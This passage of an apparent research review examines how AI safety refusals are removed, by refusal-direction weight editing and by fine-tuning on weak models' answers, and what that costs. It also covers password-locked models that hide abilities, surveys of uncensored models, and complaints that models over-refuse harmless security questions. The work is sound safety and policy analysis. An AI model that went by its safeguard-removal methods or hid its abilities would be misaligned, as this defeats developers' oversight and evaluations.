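TruthfulQA was an exception, with all five models losing accuracy on it, by 2.1 points on average. Arditi and colleagues note that Yang and colleagues saw a similar drop after fine-tuning, and suggest that the test comes close to subjects that models refuse, since it covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation. A model that objects less often may also correct false premises less often.

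Some of the loss may come from deleting a poorly chosen direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions that controlled refusal but changed a model's answers to harmless requests as little as possible. Across seven models, their method lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.1 points on average, compared with 5.6 for the original method.

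In the same study, Wollschläger and colleagues challenged the idea that each model has only one such direction. They found several that worked independently of each other, as well as cone-shaped regions in which every direction controlled refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes related work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it.

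Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction. The typical cosine similarity between two of them was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect on how often a model refused. The choice of direction mainly affected how it refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing details.

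Deleting a direction was more selective. When Joad and colleagues deleted the safety direction, most safety refusals disappeared, but the models still declined 30–50% of the requests in the other categories. This result fits the elicitation account fairly well, since a model could lose its safety refusals and still decline a question that is too incomplete to answer. But it also means *r* stands for several mechanisms, any of which might overlap with something useful.

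These experiments deleted directions, so they don't show that fine-tuning on harmful examples works the same way. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the refusal direction drifts during ordinary fine-tuning and identified this as a main cause of lost refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes two possible effects of fine-tuning, which may move the activations for harmful requests out of the region that leads to refusal or may change the region itself.

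In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), researchers put the original refusal direction back into a Llama 2 model that had been fine-tuned on medical data. Success rates fell from 31% to 4% for one type of attack and from 18.4% to 10.8% for another, but rose from 1.4% to 2.8% for a third. Fine-tuning had apparently left much of the model's refusal mechanism intact. The medical data was not meant to remove refusals, so harmful examples might damage that mechanism more.

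### When a generator's faults add up

The errors in the toy model cancel only because they are independent, and many of a weak model's faults are not. If the generator model always writes short answers, every example pushes the target model towards short answers, just as every example pushes it towards answering instead of refusing.

Let *b* be the part of each error that all the examples share, as a fraction of the push towards answering. After *n* examples, the shared part adds up to *bn*, while the random part is still about √*n*. The shared part is therefore larger once *n* exceeds 1/*b*², which is 25 examples if *b* is 0.2. With 340 examples, the shared part is 68, nearly four times the random part of 18. Using more examples from the same generator averages out its random errors but reinforces the ones it makes consistently.

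Shallow reasoning is probably a more serious habit than brevity. A weak model may skip steps, accept the first plausible answer or never check its work. It will tend to do this most on hard problems, where the target model's extra ability matters most. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than style. If so, a few hundred short answers could disturb a model's reasoning in a way they wouldn't disturb its knowledge of facts.

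Dombrowski and colleagues measured a fall in trivia ratings that may reflect a habit copied from the training responses, since the samples they published mostly asked for details instead of giving any.

Another error in the toy model is that every request has the same *r*. If a single number controlled refusal, examples about one subject would remove refusals equally on every subject. The fine-tuned GPT-4 still refused some of the harder prompts at first, so the examples must have less effect on requests that are less like them.

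### What the account predicts

If the elicitation account is right, the altered model should pick up the generator's style, including its usual length, tone and readiness to guess. The half-point difference in *LIMA* suggests that after training on a few thousand examples, a model's answers reflect the quality of those examples enough for readers, or at least a grading model, to notice.

Knowledge should be much harder to pass on. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model on a mix of facts it already knew and facts it probably didn't, and it learned the unfamiliar ones slowly. Donoway and colleagues' theory gives one reason. If a task depends on 100 separate pieces of knowledge and each example shows one at random, the model needs about 519 examples on average to see every piece at least once. For the same reason, a model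 fine-tuned on a generator's examples should have trouble learning its occasional false statements, unless the generator repeats them.

Trying to teach a model new facts can still do damage. As the model in the 2024 study eventually learned the unfamiliar facts, it became more likely to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as if they were true. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, it imitates the responses to unfamiliar questions in its training data. A generator model that guesses confidently could therefore teach the target to do the same, even if the target learns none of the generator's particular mistakes.

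Long training should do more harm than short training because, in the toy model, each example's push towards answering weakens as refusals become rarer. On the log-odds scale, log(*r*/(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the refusal rate, the push has a strength of *r*. It therefore falls from 0.95 when the model refuses 95% of the time to 0.05 when it refuses 5% of the time. The pressure to imitate the content doesn't shrink, so further training goes almost entirely into copying the generator.

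Evidence from other kinds of fine-tuning mostly supports this prediction. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), training a model on facts about new people quickly damaged its knowledge of others, well before it had learned the new facts. Mixing old facts back in helped only partly. Donoway and colleagues' measure can turn negative when training continues far too long, meaning the model has lost some of its ability to predict new examples. But damage on one measure doesn't always mean worse answers. Zhou and colleagues found that their model's answers kept improving for a while after its predictions of unseen text had begun to get worse.

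Removing the target model's refusals should not give it facts it never learned. This would give developers a reason to filter hazardous material out of the pretraining data. A short set of examples could supply a missing fact only if the generator model knew it and the training repeated it often enough.

The account also predicts that a strong model trained on a weak model's answers will stay closer to its own original accuracy than to the weak model's, as long as the weak model's mistakes are scattered. The strong model may copy the mistakes if they follow a pattern it can learn. Experiments can test this on harmless questions with known answers.

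## Training strong models on weaker models' output

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) ran experiments of this kind in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used weak models in place of people. They first fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on correct answers. The teacher then labelled new questions, making many mistakes, and the team fine-tuned a much stronger model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the stronger model on the correct answers and treated its score as the ceiling for the student.

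Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

A value of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means the weak labels were as good as correct ones. The elicitation account predicts a value above 0.5, at least when the teacher's mistakes are scattered.

One of their simpler experiments used image recognition. The teacher was AlexNet, a network from 2012 that labelled 56.6% of the test images correctly. A newer model trained on AlexNet's labels got 64.2%, and the same model trained on correct labels got 74.9%. The gap recovered was therefore

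$$\frac{64.2 - 56.6}{74.9 - 56.6} = \frac{7.6}{18.3} \approx 0.415.$$

The student clearly beat its teacher but finished closer to the teacher's score than to its own ceiling.

The share of its lead over GPT-3.5 that GPT-4 kept after safeguard removal is calculated the same way, with GPT-3.5 in the teacher's place and the original GPT-4 as the ceiling. Those shares were much higher, between 87% and 95%, but they came from tests on subjects that the training examples hardly covered. Burns and colleagues tested their students on the same task that the weak teacher had labelled, which is a harder test and closer to measuring ability on refused tasks.

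### Where students beat their teachers

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family that had only been pretrained. The largest took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, such as deciding whether an answer to a science question is correct, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when their teachers were far weaker. The largest students often recovered more than 50%.

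The prediction holds for many of the language tasks when the students are large, but it fails on two other tasks. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest teachers, though they could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. For a given teacher, larger students recovered less of the gap. The other task, taken from ChatGPT's training, was to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap on this task and almost never more than 20%.

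Some of the chess students did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. The GPT-4 family had been pretrained on many chess games, and fine-tuning on labels from a much weaker player made these students' moves worse. The comparison with the original model matters most for safeguard removal, because a target model can usually do the task before anyone fine-tunes it.

Burns and colleagues found that students copied some of their teachers' errors. Students' agreement with their teachers was often higher than the teachers' accuracy. If a teacher is right 70% of the time and its student agrees with it 80% of the time, for example, the two must agree on a wrong answer at least 10% of the time. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to memorise them.

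The student also copied the teacher more as training went on. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first, then got worse before finishing its first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping when the student performed best would have raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points, but identifying that point requires the correct answers.

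In another set of experiments, the team varied the kind of mistakes the teacher made while keeping its accuracy the same. The student ignored most random mistakes and ended up far more accurate than its labels, but it hardly improved on its teacher when the mistakes followed a pattern it could easily reproduce. In the most extreme version, the team wrote the teacher's answer into each question, and the average recovery fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. These results are good evidence for the toy model's distinction between scattered errors and shared ones.

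Students seem to have kept their knowledge even when they gave bad answers. For some of the language tasks, the team trained a simple classifier to read the correct answer from the model's internal activations. The classifier was right 72% of the time before any fine-tuning and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. Training on weak labels therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, although the model's own answers still repeated some of the teacher's mistakes.

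A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), reaches compatible conclusions. Its error bounds imply that the teacher must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and that long training makes the student overfit to the teacher's labels.

These results are only indirect evidence about safeguard removal. The student models learned from thousands of one-word labels or single chess moves rather than a few hundred written answers, and they had not yet been trained as assistants.

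### Hiding an ability and recovering it

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid an ability in a model and then tried to recover it by fine-tuning. This setup is closer to the case of a model that can do something but won't.

To hide the ability, they trained a model of about 7 billion parameters to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a far weaker model, such as the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. They did this for coding, competition maths, MMLU questions and explaining mistakes in code. The model's score with the password showed how much ability was hidden, so it served the same purpose as the sister model in the beekeeping example.

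A small number of good demonstrations was enough to recover most of the models' performance. For tasks with long written answers, one demonstration was often enough, though the model had to train on it many times. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. With good demonstrations, the models nearly reached their performance ceiling on every task except explaining mistakes in code.

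Fine-tuning on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, recovered only part of the ability. The unlocked models did better than Llama 7B itself but often performed far below their full ability, and adding more demonstrations didn't fix this. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened the conclusions of a 2024 safety evaluation in which Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. If weaker demonstrations leave some of the ability hidden, such an evaluation could underestimate what the model can do.

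The training also restored abilities that the examples didn't cover. Demonstrations from one branch of maths recovered performance in the others, and training on coding or maths alone helped with both. This usually worked even when each subject had its own password. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that training on examples from some categories of harm removed refusals in categories left out of the training.

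The team also tried rewarding correct answers instead of training on demonstrations. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability. It worked much less well for maths when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, because Pythia-1B was so bad at maths that the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

A password-locked model has learned to give bad answers, so weak demonstrations partly reinforce the behaviour that hides its ability, whereas a model that refuses has learned to give no answer and may be less affected. However, Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their locked models to do the tasks well when given the password, which probably made that ability unusually easy to recover. They warn that abilities hidden in other ways may be harder to bring out.

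They also tested whether the lock was easy to remove only because they had added it late. In a toy task, they compared small models that had learned the lock from the start with models that learned it in a later round of fine-tuning. The first group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but still not many. Refusal training also mostly comes late, which may be one reason it is easy to undo.

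### What imitation does to an existing assistant

The closest evidence on how imitation affects a model that is already an assistant is in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, by Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned the instruction-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on answers from models that people had ranked below even the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In a separate experiment, they trained it on its own answers to 50,000 prompts. The average in the table covers eight tests of knowledge, maths, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and following instructions. One of the eight, AlpacaEval 2, grades written answers to ordinary requests.

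| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.8 | 24.9 | 63.9 |
| After imitating its own answers | 72.2 | 24.3 | 62.7 |
| After imitating weaker models | 65.7 | 8.9 | 56.1 |

The model's average score fell by 1.2 points after imitating its own answers and by 7.8 points after imitating weaker models. The two experiments used different prompts, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that most of the 7.8-point loss came from the quality of the training answers rather than from fine-tuning itself. The smaller Llama originally averaged 57.8, so the larger model lost its entire average lead. The loss was largest on written answers. On MMLU, where the smaller model scored 62.9, the larger model kept about 31% of its lead.

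The result from Geng and colleagues is the most serious evidence that a weak generator can do harm. It is compatible with the small losses in the GPT-4 study because the two sets of examples covered different requests. Geng and colleagues trained on general requests and tested general abilities, while Zhan and colleagues trained GPT-4 on harmful requests and tested general abilities, which had little to do with their examples. If the same kind of damage occurs when safeguards are removed, it should appear mainly in the answers to harmful requests. The number of examples may also matter, because 340 answers give a model far less to imitate than tens of thousands.

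A smaller experiment in the same study shows how a model picks up a habit. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it averaged 4.4, about half of the way to the examples. After fine-tuning on answers with two, it averaged 2.9, about three-quarters of the way. The toy model predicts this kind of shift for any habit that all the examples share.

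Geng and colleagues also fine-tuned a target model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, separately on answers from each of six Qwen2.5 models ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Only generators stronger than the target improved it, and the gains rose steadily with the generator's strength. Since the target and the source of the prompts stayed the same, this is good evidence that generator quality matters when a model imitates answers to ordinary requests.

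Weak answers can be useful if a model learns from the difference between them. In preference training, each example has two answers, and the training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. Llama 3.1 8B's average fell to 56.1 when it was trained on weak answers alone, but rose to 64.5 when each of those answers was paired with an even weaker one. Tülu-3-8B-SFT rose from 57.2 to 63.4 with pairs from Qwen models of 3 and 1.5 billion parameters. It reached 63.0 with the original Tülu training data, which relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o to choose the better answers.

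Geng and colleagues' explanation resembles the toy model. Two weak teachers both make mistakes, but the difference between them still points towards better answers, provided their mistakes aren't the same as the student's. They proved this for a simple classifier with many input features, where the teachers' mistakes rarely overlap with the student's. The result doesn't support the claim about GPT-4, though, because Zhan and colleagues trained it to imitate single answers.

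### When a weaker generator is the better choice

Sometimes a weaker model produces better training data than a stronger one. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared maths solutions written by two of Google's Gemma2 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. With the same amount of computation, the smaller model could write about three solutions for every one from the larger model. The researchers discarded every solution with a wrong final answer and fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter model on the rest.

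On competition maths, the larger model learned more from the smaller model's solutions than from its own. The relative gain in accuracy was 5.8% with a small budget and 4.3% with one ten times as large. On grade-school problems, the gain was only 1.2% with the small budget and 1.5% with the large one. With three attempts per problem, the smaller model had solved more of the training problems and found more ways of solving them. Further tests showed that both helped.

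Many of the smaller model's solutions reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The researchers checked 50 solutions from each model by hand and found this more often in the smaller model's, by 7 percentage points on competition maths. Yet models trained on its solutions were no more likely to reason badly than models trained on the larger model's, as graded by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The faults may have been too varied for the trained models to learn.

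The weaker generator's data was worse than the stronger generator's when both supplied the same number of solutions instead of using the same budget. It was also slightly worse when Bansal and colleagues stopped discarding wrong answers, which made up more than 65% of the solutions from both models. Using a language model to filter out wrong answers lowered that share to about 25%, but the stronger generator's data was still slightly better.

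Safeguard removal typically meets neither condition. A few hundred examples are enough to remove refusals, so an attacker gains little from a cheaper generator that can write thousands. Filtering is a bigger difference, because harmful requests seldom have an answer key, and the filtering for GPT-4 checked only for compliance. The results on maths therefore don't show that a weak model's unfiltered answers would do no harm to the model trained on them.

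### Style, facts and ability

Other evidence comes from the opposite direction, training weaker models on stronger models' output. In 2023 many developers fine-tuned open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of training data.

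In blind comparisons, crowd workers judged about 70% of answers from the best model trained to imitate ChatGPT to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions about Wikipedia subjects, and coding, the imitators did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. In one example, an imitator's answer to a technical question about machine learning matched ChatGPT's layout and confident tone but was almost entirely wrong.

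This result fits the elicitation account well, though some people take it as evidence that models can't learn much by imitation, which would count against the claim about GPT-4. If tens of thousands of ChatGPT's answers couldn't give a weaker model ChatGPT's knowledge, 340 answers from Llama could hardly have taught GPT-4 anything it didn't already know. The result also supports the prediction that a strong target will pick up its weak generator's style.

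Gudibande and colleagues found that some scores fell even though the generator was stronger than the target, so a fall after safeguard removal doesn't prove that the generator's weakness caused it. They suspected the cause was a mismatch between conversational training data and the format of the tests. Their crowd workers also missed factual errors in well-written answers, which is a reason to be wary of any study in which non-specialists judged a fine-tuned model's answers useful.

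Narrow imitation had a much larger effect on the kind of question it targeted than broad imitation did. Training on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers greatly improved accuracy on questions of that type, bringing it close to ChatGPT's. The team couldn't tell how much of the gain came from new knowledge and how much from better use of old knowledge. Since narrow training had the larger effect, a training set about a single refused subject might change a model's answers on that subject more than a mixed set would.

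A weak generator could also do harm by putting false statements in the training data. A stronger target already knows most of the true facts that a weak model knows, so the statements that are unfamiliar to the target are more likely to be false. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* reports that a model's tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion to the number of unfamiliar facts it had learned. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* describes later work in which names from newly learned facts became more likely to appear even in unrelated contexts, so the damage could spread to subjects outside the training set.

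Models learn unfamiliar facts slowly, so a short run on a few hundred examples would probably end before those facts did much harm. These studies also mostly used short factual questions, and hallucination may work differently in long answers with several steps.

### Which conditions apply to safeguard removal

The GPT-4 experiment showed that a weak generator is good enough to make a model stop refusing. It is less certain that the model then answers as well as it could. The experiments on harmless tasks suggest that it will come close if it already has the knowledge, the training set is small, the training is short, and someone has removed the wrong answers. Researchers have tested some of these conditions on real refusals much more than others.

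The best evidence is about knowledge the model already has. In its tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI brought out far more ability in biology than in computer security, but it trained the model with rewards rather than on a weak model's answers.

Models fine-tuned on small training sets have generally stayed good at ordinary tasks, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with 100 harmful examples. To show that the small size is why, researchers would have to measure a strong model's ability as they train it on more answers from weaker models, which Zhan and colleagues did not do.

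There is less evidence about the effect of training length. Qi and colleagues removed most of Llama 2's refusals with only six weight updates, which leaves little time for copying a generator's faults, but they tracked harmfulness, not ability, over those updates. Heavy training probably explains the badly impaired version of Qwen3-8B that Hossain and colleagues found, although their search changed several settings at once.

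The GPT-4 study didn't test filtering for correctness. This condition is the hardest to test on requests that models actually refuse, because it needs experts who can recognise a wrong answer.

The strength of the generator is separate from all four conditions. Zhan and colleagues used a different generator from Yang and colleagues, but the two studies also differed in their targets, prompts and tests, so comparing them can't isolate the generator's effect. Geng and colleagues' experiment with six Qwen generators has the right design to do this, and researchers could repeat it on models trained to refuse maths.

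## What safeguard removal costs, and the altered models in circulation

Using a weak model to write the responses affects the price of safeguard removal as well as the quality of the result. Removing refusals by fine-tuning takes prompts, responses, some filtering of them, computing time, and a person who knows how to run the training. Zhan and colleagues estimated the total for GPT-4 at under $245. The responses were the cheapest item, at about $2, because a model wrote them.

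### What a generator model saves

Human writers would have cost far more. If an assistant earning the $17 an hour in that estimate had spent 15 minutes on each of the 340 answers in the training set, the work would have taken 85 hours and cost $1,445. Specialists would presumably have charged several times as much, and many would have refused the work. Using a model adds the cost of filtering, but the responses and filtering together cost only about $45.

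An attacker also doesn't need an unrestricted model as strong as the target, because a weaker model can write the training answers, provided they are good enough. If the answers had to be as good as the target's own, only someone who already had such a strong unrestricted model could produce them, and that person would have little reason to alter another one.

How much money the generator saves depends on the number of examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 with only ten. At the rates assumed above, a person could write ten answers in two and a half hours, for about $43. With so few examples, the saving hardly matters. The more important part of the claim about weak generators is that the person or model writing the examples doesn't have to know the subject well.

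### Published costs from 2023 to 2026

The published figures cover different things, so they don't show how the price has changed over time. The last row comes from a Financial Times report of May 2026, published in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

| Work | Target model | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 (hosted) | Under $245 | Prompts, responses, filtering and an estimated training fee |
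| Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 (hosted) | A few dollars at most | The training fee for ten examples |
| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2 70B | Under $200 | Fine-tuning on one graphics card |
| Wallace and colleagues, 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Millions of dollars | An assumed computing budget |
| The Irish Times, 2026 | Llama 3.3 | Under 10 minutes | Running a ready-made weight-editing tool |

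The gpt-oss figure also includes the cost of teaching the model new skills, so it isn't the price of removing refusals alone. The other dollar figures were already so low in 2023 that they had little room to fall. None of them includes the value of the researchers' expertise, and the need for that expertise has changed more than the dollar costs have.

The Financial Times journalists used a publicly available tool that automates weight editing and reported needing no specialist hardware. In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from the same month, Noam Schwartz of the AI security company Alice said that removing refusals used to be a job for a senior data scientist, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it.

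Such claims fit small models better than large ones. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, while one with 70 billion, such as Llama 3.3, takes up 140, more memory than an ordinary laptop has. The journalists presumably worked with a compressed copy or rented a machine. A larger model makes the hardware more expensive but doesn't rule out the method. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) includes experiments with weight editing on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

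*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much expertise it takes to remove safeguards. The company searched Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, for altered models uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026. According to 10a Labs, removing refusals took a working knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025, when the automated tool came into use. Uploads of newly altered models rose from about 89 a month over the previous 22 months to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

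The tool probably doesn't account for the whole increase. It produced 54% of the new models in early 2026, and the remainder, about 155 a month, is still well above the old rate of 89. The tool may have produced some of those too, since 10a Labs couldn't identify the method used for 21% of the altered models. But there were also more open-weight models to alter, and perhaps more people who wanted to alter them.

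The tool does seem to have made it easier to produce more than one altered model. About 49% of its users published only one, compared with 69–75% of people who used fine-tuning.

### Where training examples still matter

Weight editing needs no written responses, so it avoids most of the costs of preparing training data for open-weight models. Weight-edited models on Hugging Face now outnumber those altered in other ways, according to research by NCITE, a US government-supported counterterrorism research consortium, cited by WXXI News.

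Most of the altered models that people download were therefore made without training data from a generator model, so their number isn't evidence that mediocre training data is good enough.

Whether a weaker model can write the examples matters most in hosted fine-tuning, where the customer can't edit the weights.

### Stronger generators

In the 2023 experiment, an uncensored Llama 2 wrote the training data used to remove GPT-4's safeguards. An open-weight model chosen for that job today would be far stronger than the GPT-4 model in that experiment. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. The first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126.0, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6.

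The relevant target for a current attack is a current model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Individual models may be further behind. Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 (150.0), released eight months before it, and lower than Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months before it. Its margin of error includes both scores.

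Other estimates vary with the subject and the test:

- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's AI testing centre, rated this open-weight model from June 2026 about level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In computer security it was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Those are lags of roughly six and four months.
- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from its British counterpart, put the lag in computer security at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
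- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later figure for computer security, from October 2026, of six to seven months.

It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI found it narrowing in computer security, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it has widened slightly in general ability since October 2025. But all of these figures are well under a year, the upper limit given in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

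Geng and colleagues found that models learned more from stronger generators, so with a smaller gap between the unrestricted generator and the target, the quality of the training answers should be less of a problem than it was in 2023. But an attacker who can already run an unrestricted generator only a few months behind the target also has less to gain from altering the target.

### How many altered models there are

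In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models whose refusals had been removed by weight editing, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, November 2026) reports that in July, more than 6,500 models on the site carried one of three labels for removed safeguards. The July count includes more labels than the May count, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth over those two months.

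Many of the entries are copies. 10a Labs found 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 repackaged versions, or about 2.4 copies per original. The copies were mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers, and three accounts made just over half of the copies. If NPR's count of 6,000 models has a similar mix, it includes about 1,800 separate alterations.

Totals also depend on how researchers search. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, started with 17,104 models, most of them found by searching Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored". 10a Labs started with a similar number, 17,727, and discarded 30% as false positives. Removing the same share from the earlier study's total would leave about 12,000, close to the 11,000 uncensored models that, by 10a Labs' account, the study eventually identified. 10a Labs' filtered figures are also uncertain,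 because it classified the models with one pass of GPT-5 and didn't check the results against human judgements.

The developer of the automated tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. The number of models is plausible only if it includes copies. At the rate 10a Labs measured, the tool would have produced roughly 1,200 originals by May 2026. Adding 2.4 copies of each would bring the total to about 4,000. The download figure is harder to check. It averages about 3,700 per model, but one person can download several models, or the same one many times, and automated systems can download models that nobody uses.

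A model labeled "uncensored" may still refuse harmful requests. In July 2026, Multiverse Computing released altered versions of two Chinese models for research and journalism. The company said in *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) that it had removed restrictions on certain censored topics and kept the refusals of harmful requests. A count of models that answer harmful requests could easily include such models if it relied on labels.

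### Ability and use

Downloads are evidence of demand, but none of these counts measures how well the altered models work. A model that had lost a fifth of its ability might be just as popular if its users mainly wanted one that wouldn't refuse.

Most of the altered models were probably not very capable even before they were altered. 10a Labs found that 41% had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a convenient size for a home computer. The number of altered models in circulation is therefore a poor measure of how many people have an unrestricted model near the frontier.

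The descriptions that uploaders publish with their models don't show whether the models kept their abilities either. Stokel-Walker reports that one uploader claims, based on the uploader's own tests, that a model refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Even if that figure is right, it measures the model's willingness to answer rather than its ability. In tests by the Financial Times and Alice, altered models answered requests that the originals had refused, but the published account doesn't compare the models' abilities before and after they were altered.

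In September 2026, Anthropic tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3. According to Stokel-Walker, the model exploited known weaknesses in web browsers in 12% of attempts. In another set of tests, Anthropic found that the model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. That second result measures willingness rather than ability, and neither result shows whether removing the safeguards changed the 12% success rate.

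Researchers know even less about what people do with these models. Someone who runs a model at home leaves no record with its developer, and the cases WXXI News describes are anecdotes, such as posts on social media and online forums.

10a Labs looked for indirect evidence in public software and found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that used or recommended an altered model. General chatbots made up 37%, while security tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, again without human checks. Many of the applications may have few users or none.

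Developers were publishing about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before the automated tool made altered models much more plentiful. 10a Labs attributes the rise to services that made such models easier to install. If so, the difficulty of running altered models may have limited their use more than the difficulty of removing refusals did.

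### Paying for access to an altered model

Customers of commercial services that sell access to altered models need no training examples, hardware or expertise. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes a Palo Alto company, started in 2025, that began selling access to its latest model, an altered version of GLM-5.3, in September 2026. 10a Labs describes a service that predates this company. It commissioned an altered model from a well-known hobbyist and charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its uncensored models.

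The Palo Alto company removed the refusals by weight editing and says on its website that the original model's reasoning and coding abilities "carry over unchanged". The company has a commercial interest in saying so, and edited versions of other reasoning models have generally done worse on hard problems. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the service's models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm.

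Abliteration.ai presents its product as a tool for defence. One of its founders argues that security teams have to reproduce attackers' behaviour to prepare for it, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Customers can add a moderation layer with their own rules, but the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks, so it had no reliable way to tell defenders from attackers.

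People argue for altered models because safety-trained models sometimes refuse legitimate security work, as Isaac and Gervais's did. Gizmodo reports that many of Anthropic's customers complained when Claude Fable 5 declined harmless questions about security and biology. Hadetskyi and colleagues argue that safety training, though essential, doesn't distinguish between fields or between levels of potential harm. Schwartz, who warns about how easy it has become to remove safeguards, told NPR that unrestricted models can help with security research and with catching criminals. A researcher at NCITE added that police might use such models to simulate terrorist attacks.

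The developer of the automated tool compares a language model to a search engine and objects to a handful of companies deciding what it may answer. He also told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

Security firms disagree about how useful altered models are. Some told TechCrunch that the models are valuable for advanced testing of their clients' defences, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models for this testing.

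## What follows for hosted fine-tuning

The evidence weakens the case for offering fine-tuning with few precautions. Moderate training usually reduces a model's general ability only slightly, so removing its refusals is unlikely to ruin it. A few mediocre examples can stop it refusing, so the training data may not need a specialist to write it. It is less certain how well the model then handles the requests it used to refuse, but a provider can hardly count on it handling them badly.

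Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute for AI research, published a policy brief on the study that removed GPT-3.5's safeguards with ten training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. The researchers warned in the brief that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. But a provider can still choose its customers, read their training data, control the training, test and repair the finished model, and monitor its use.

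### What providers offer in late 2026

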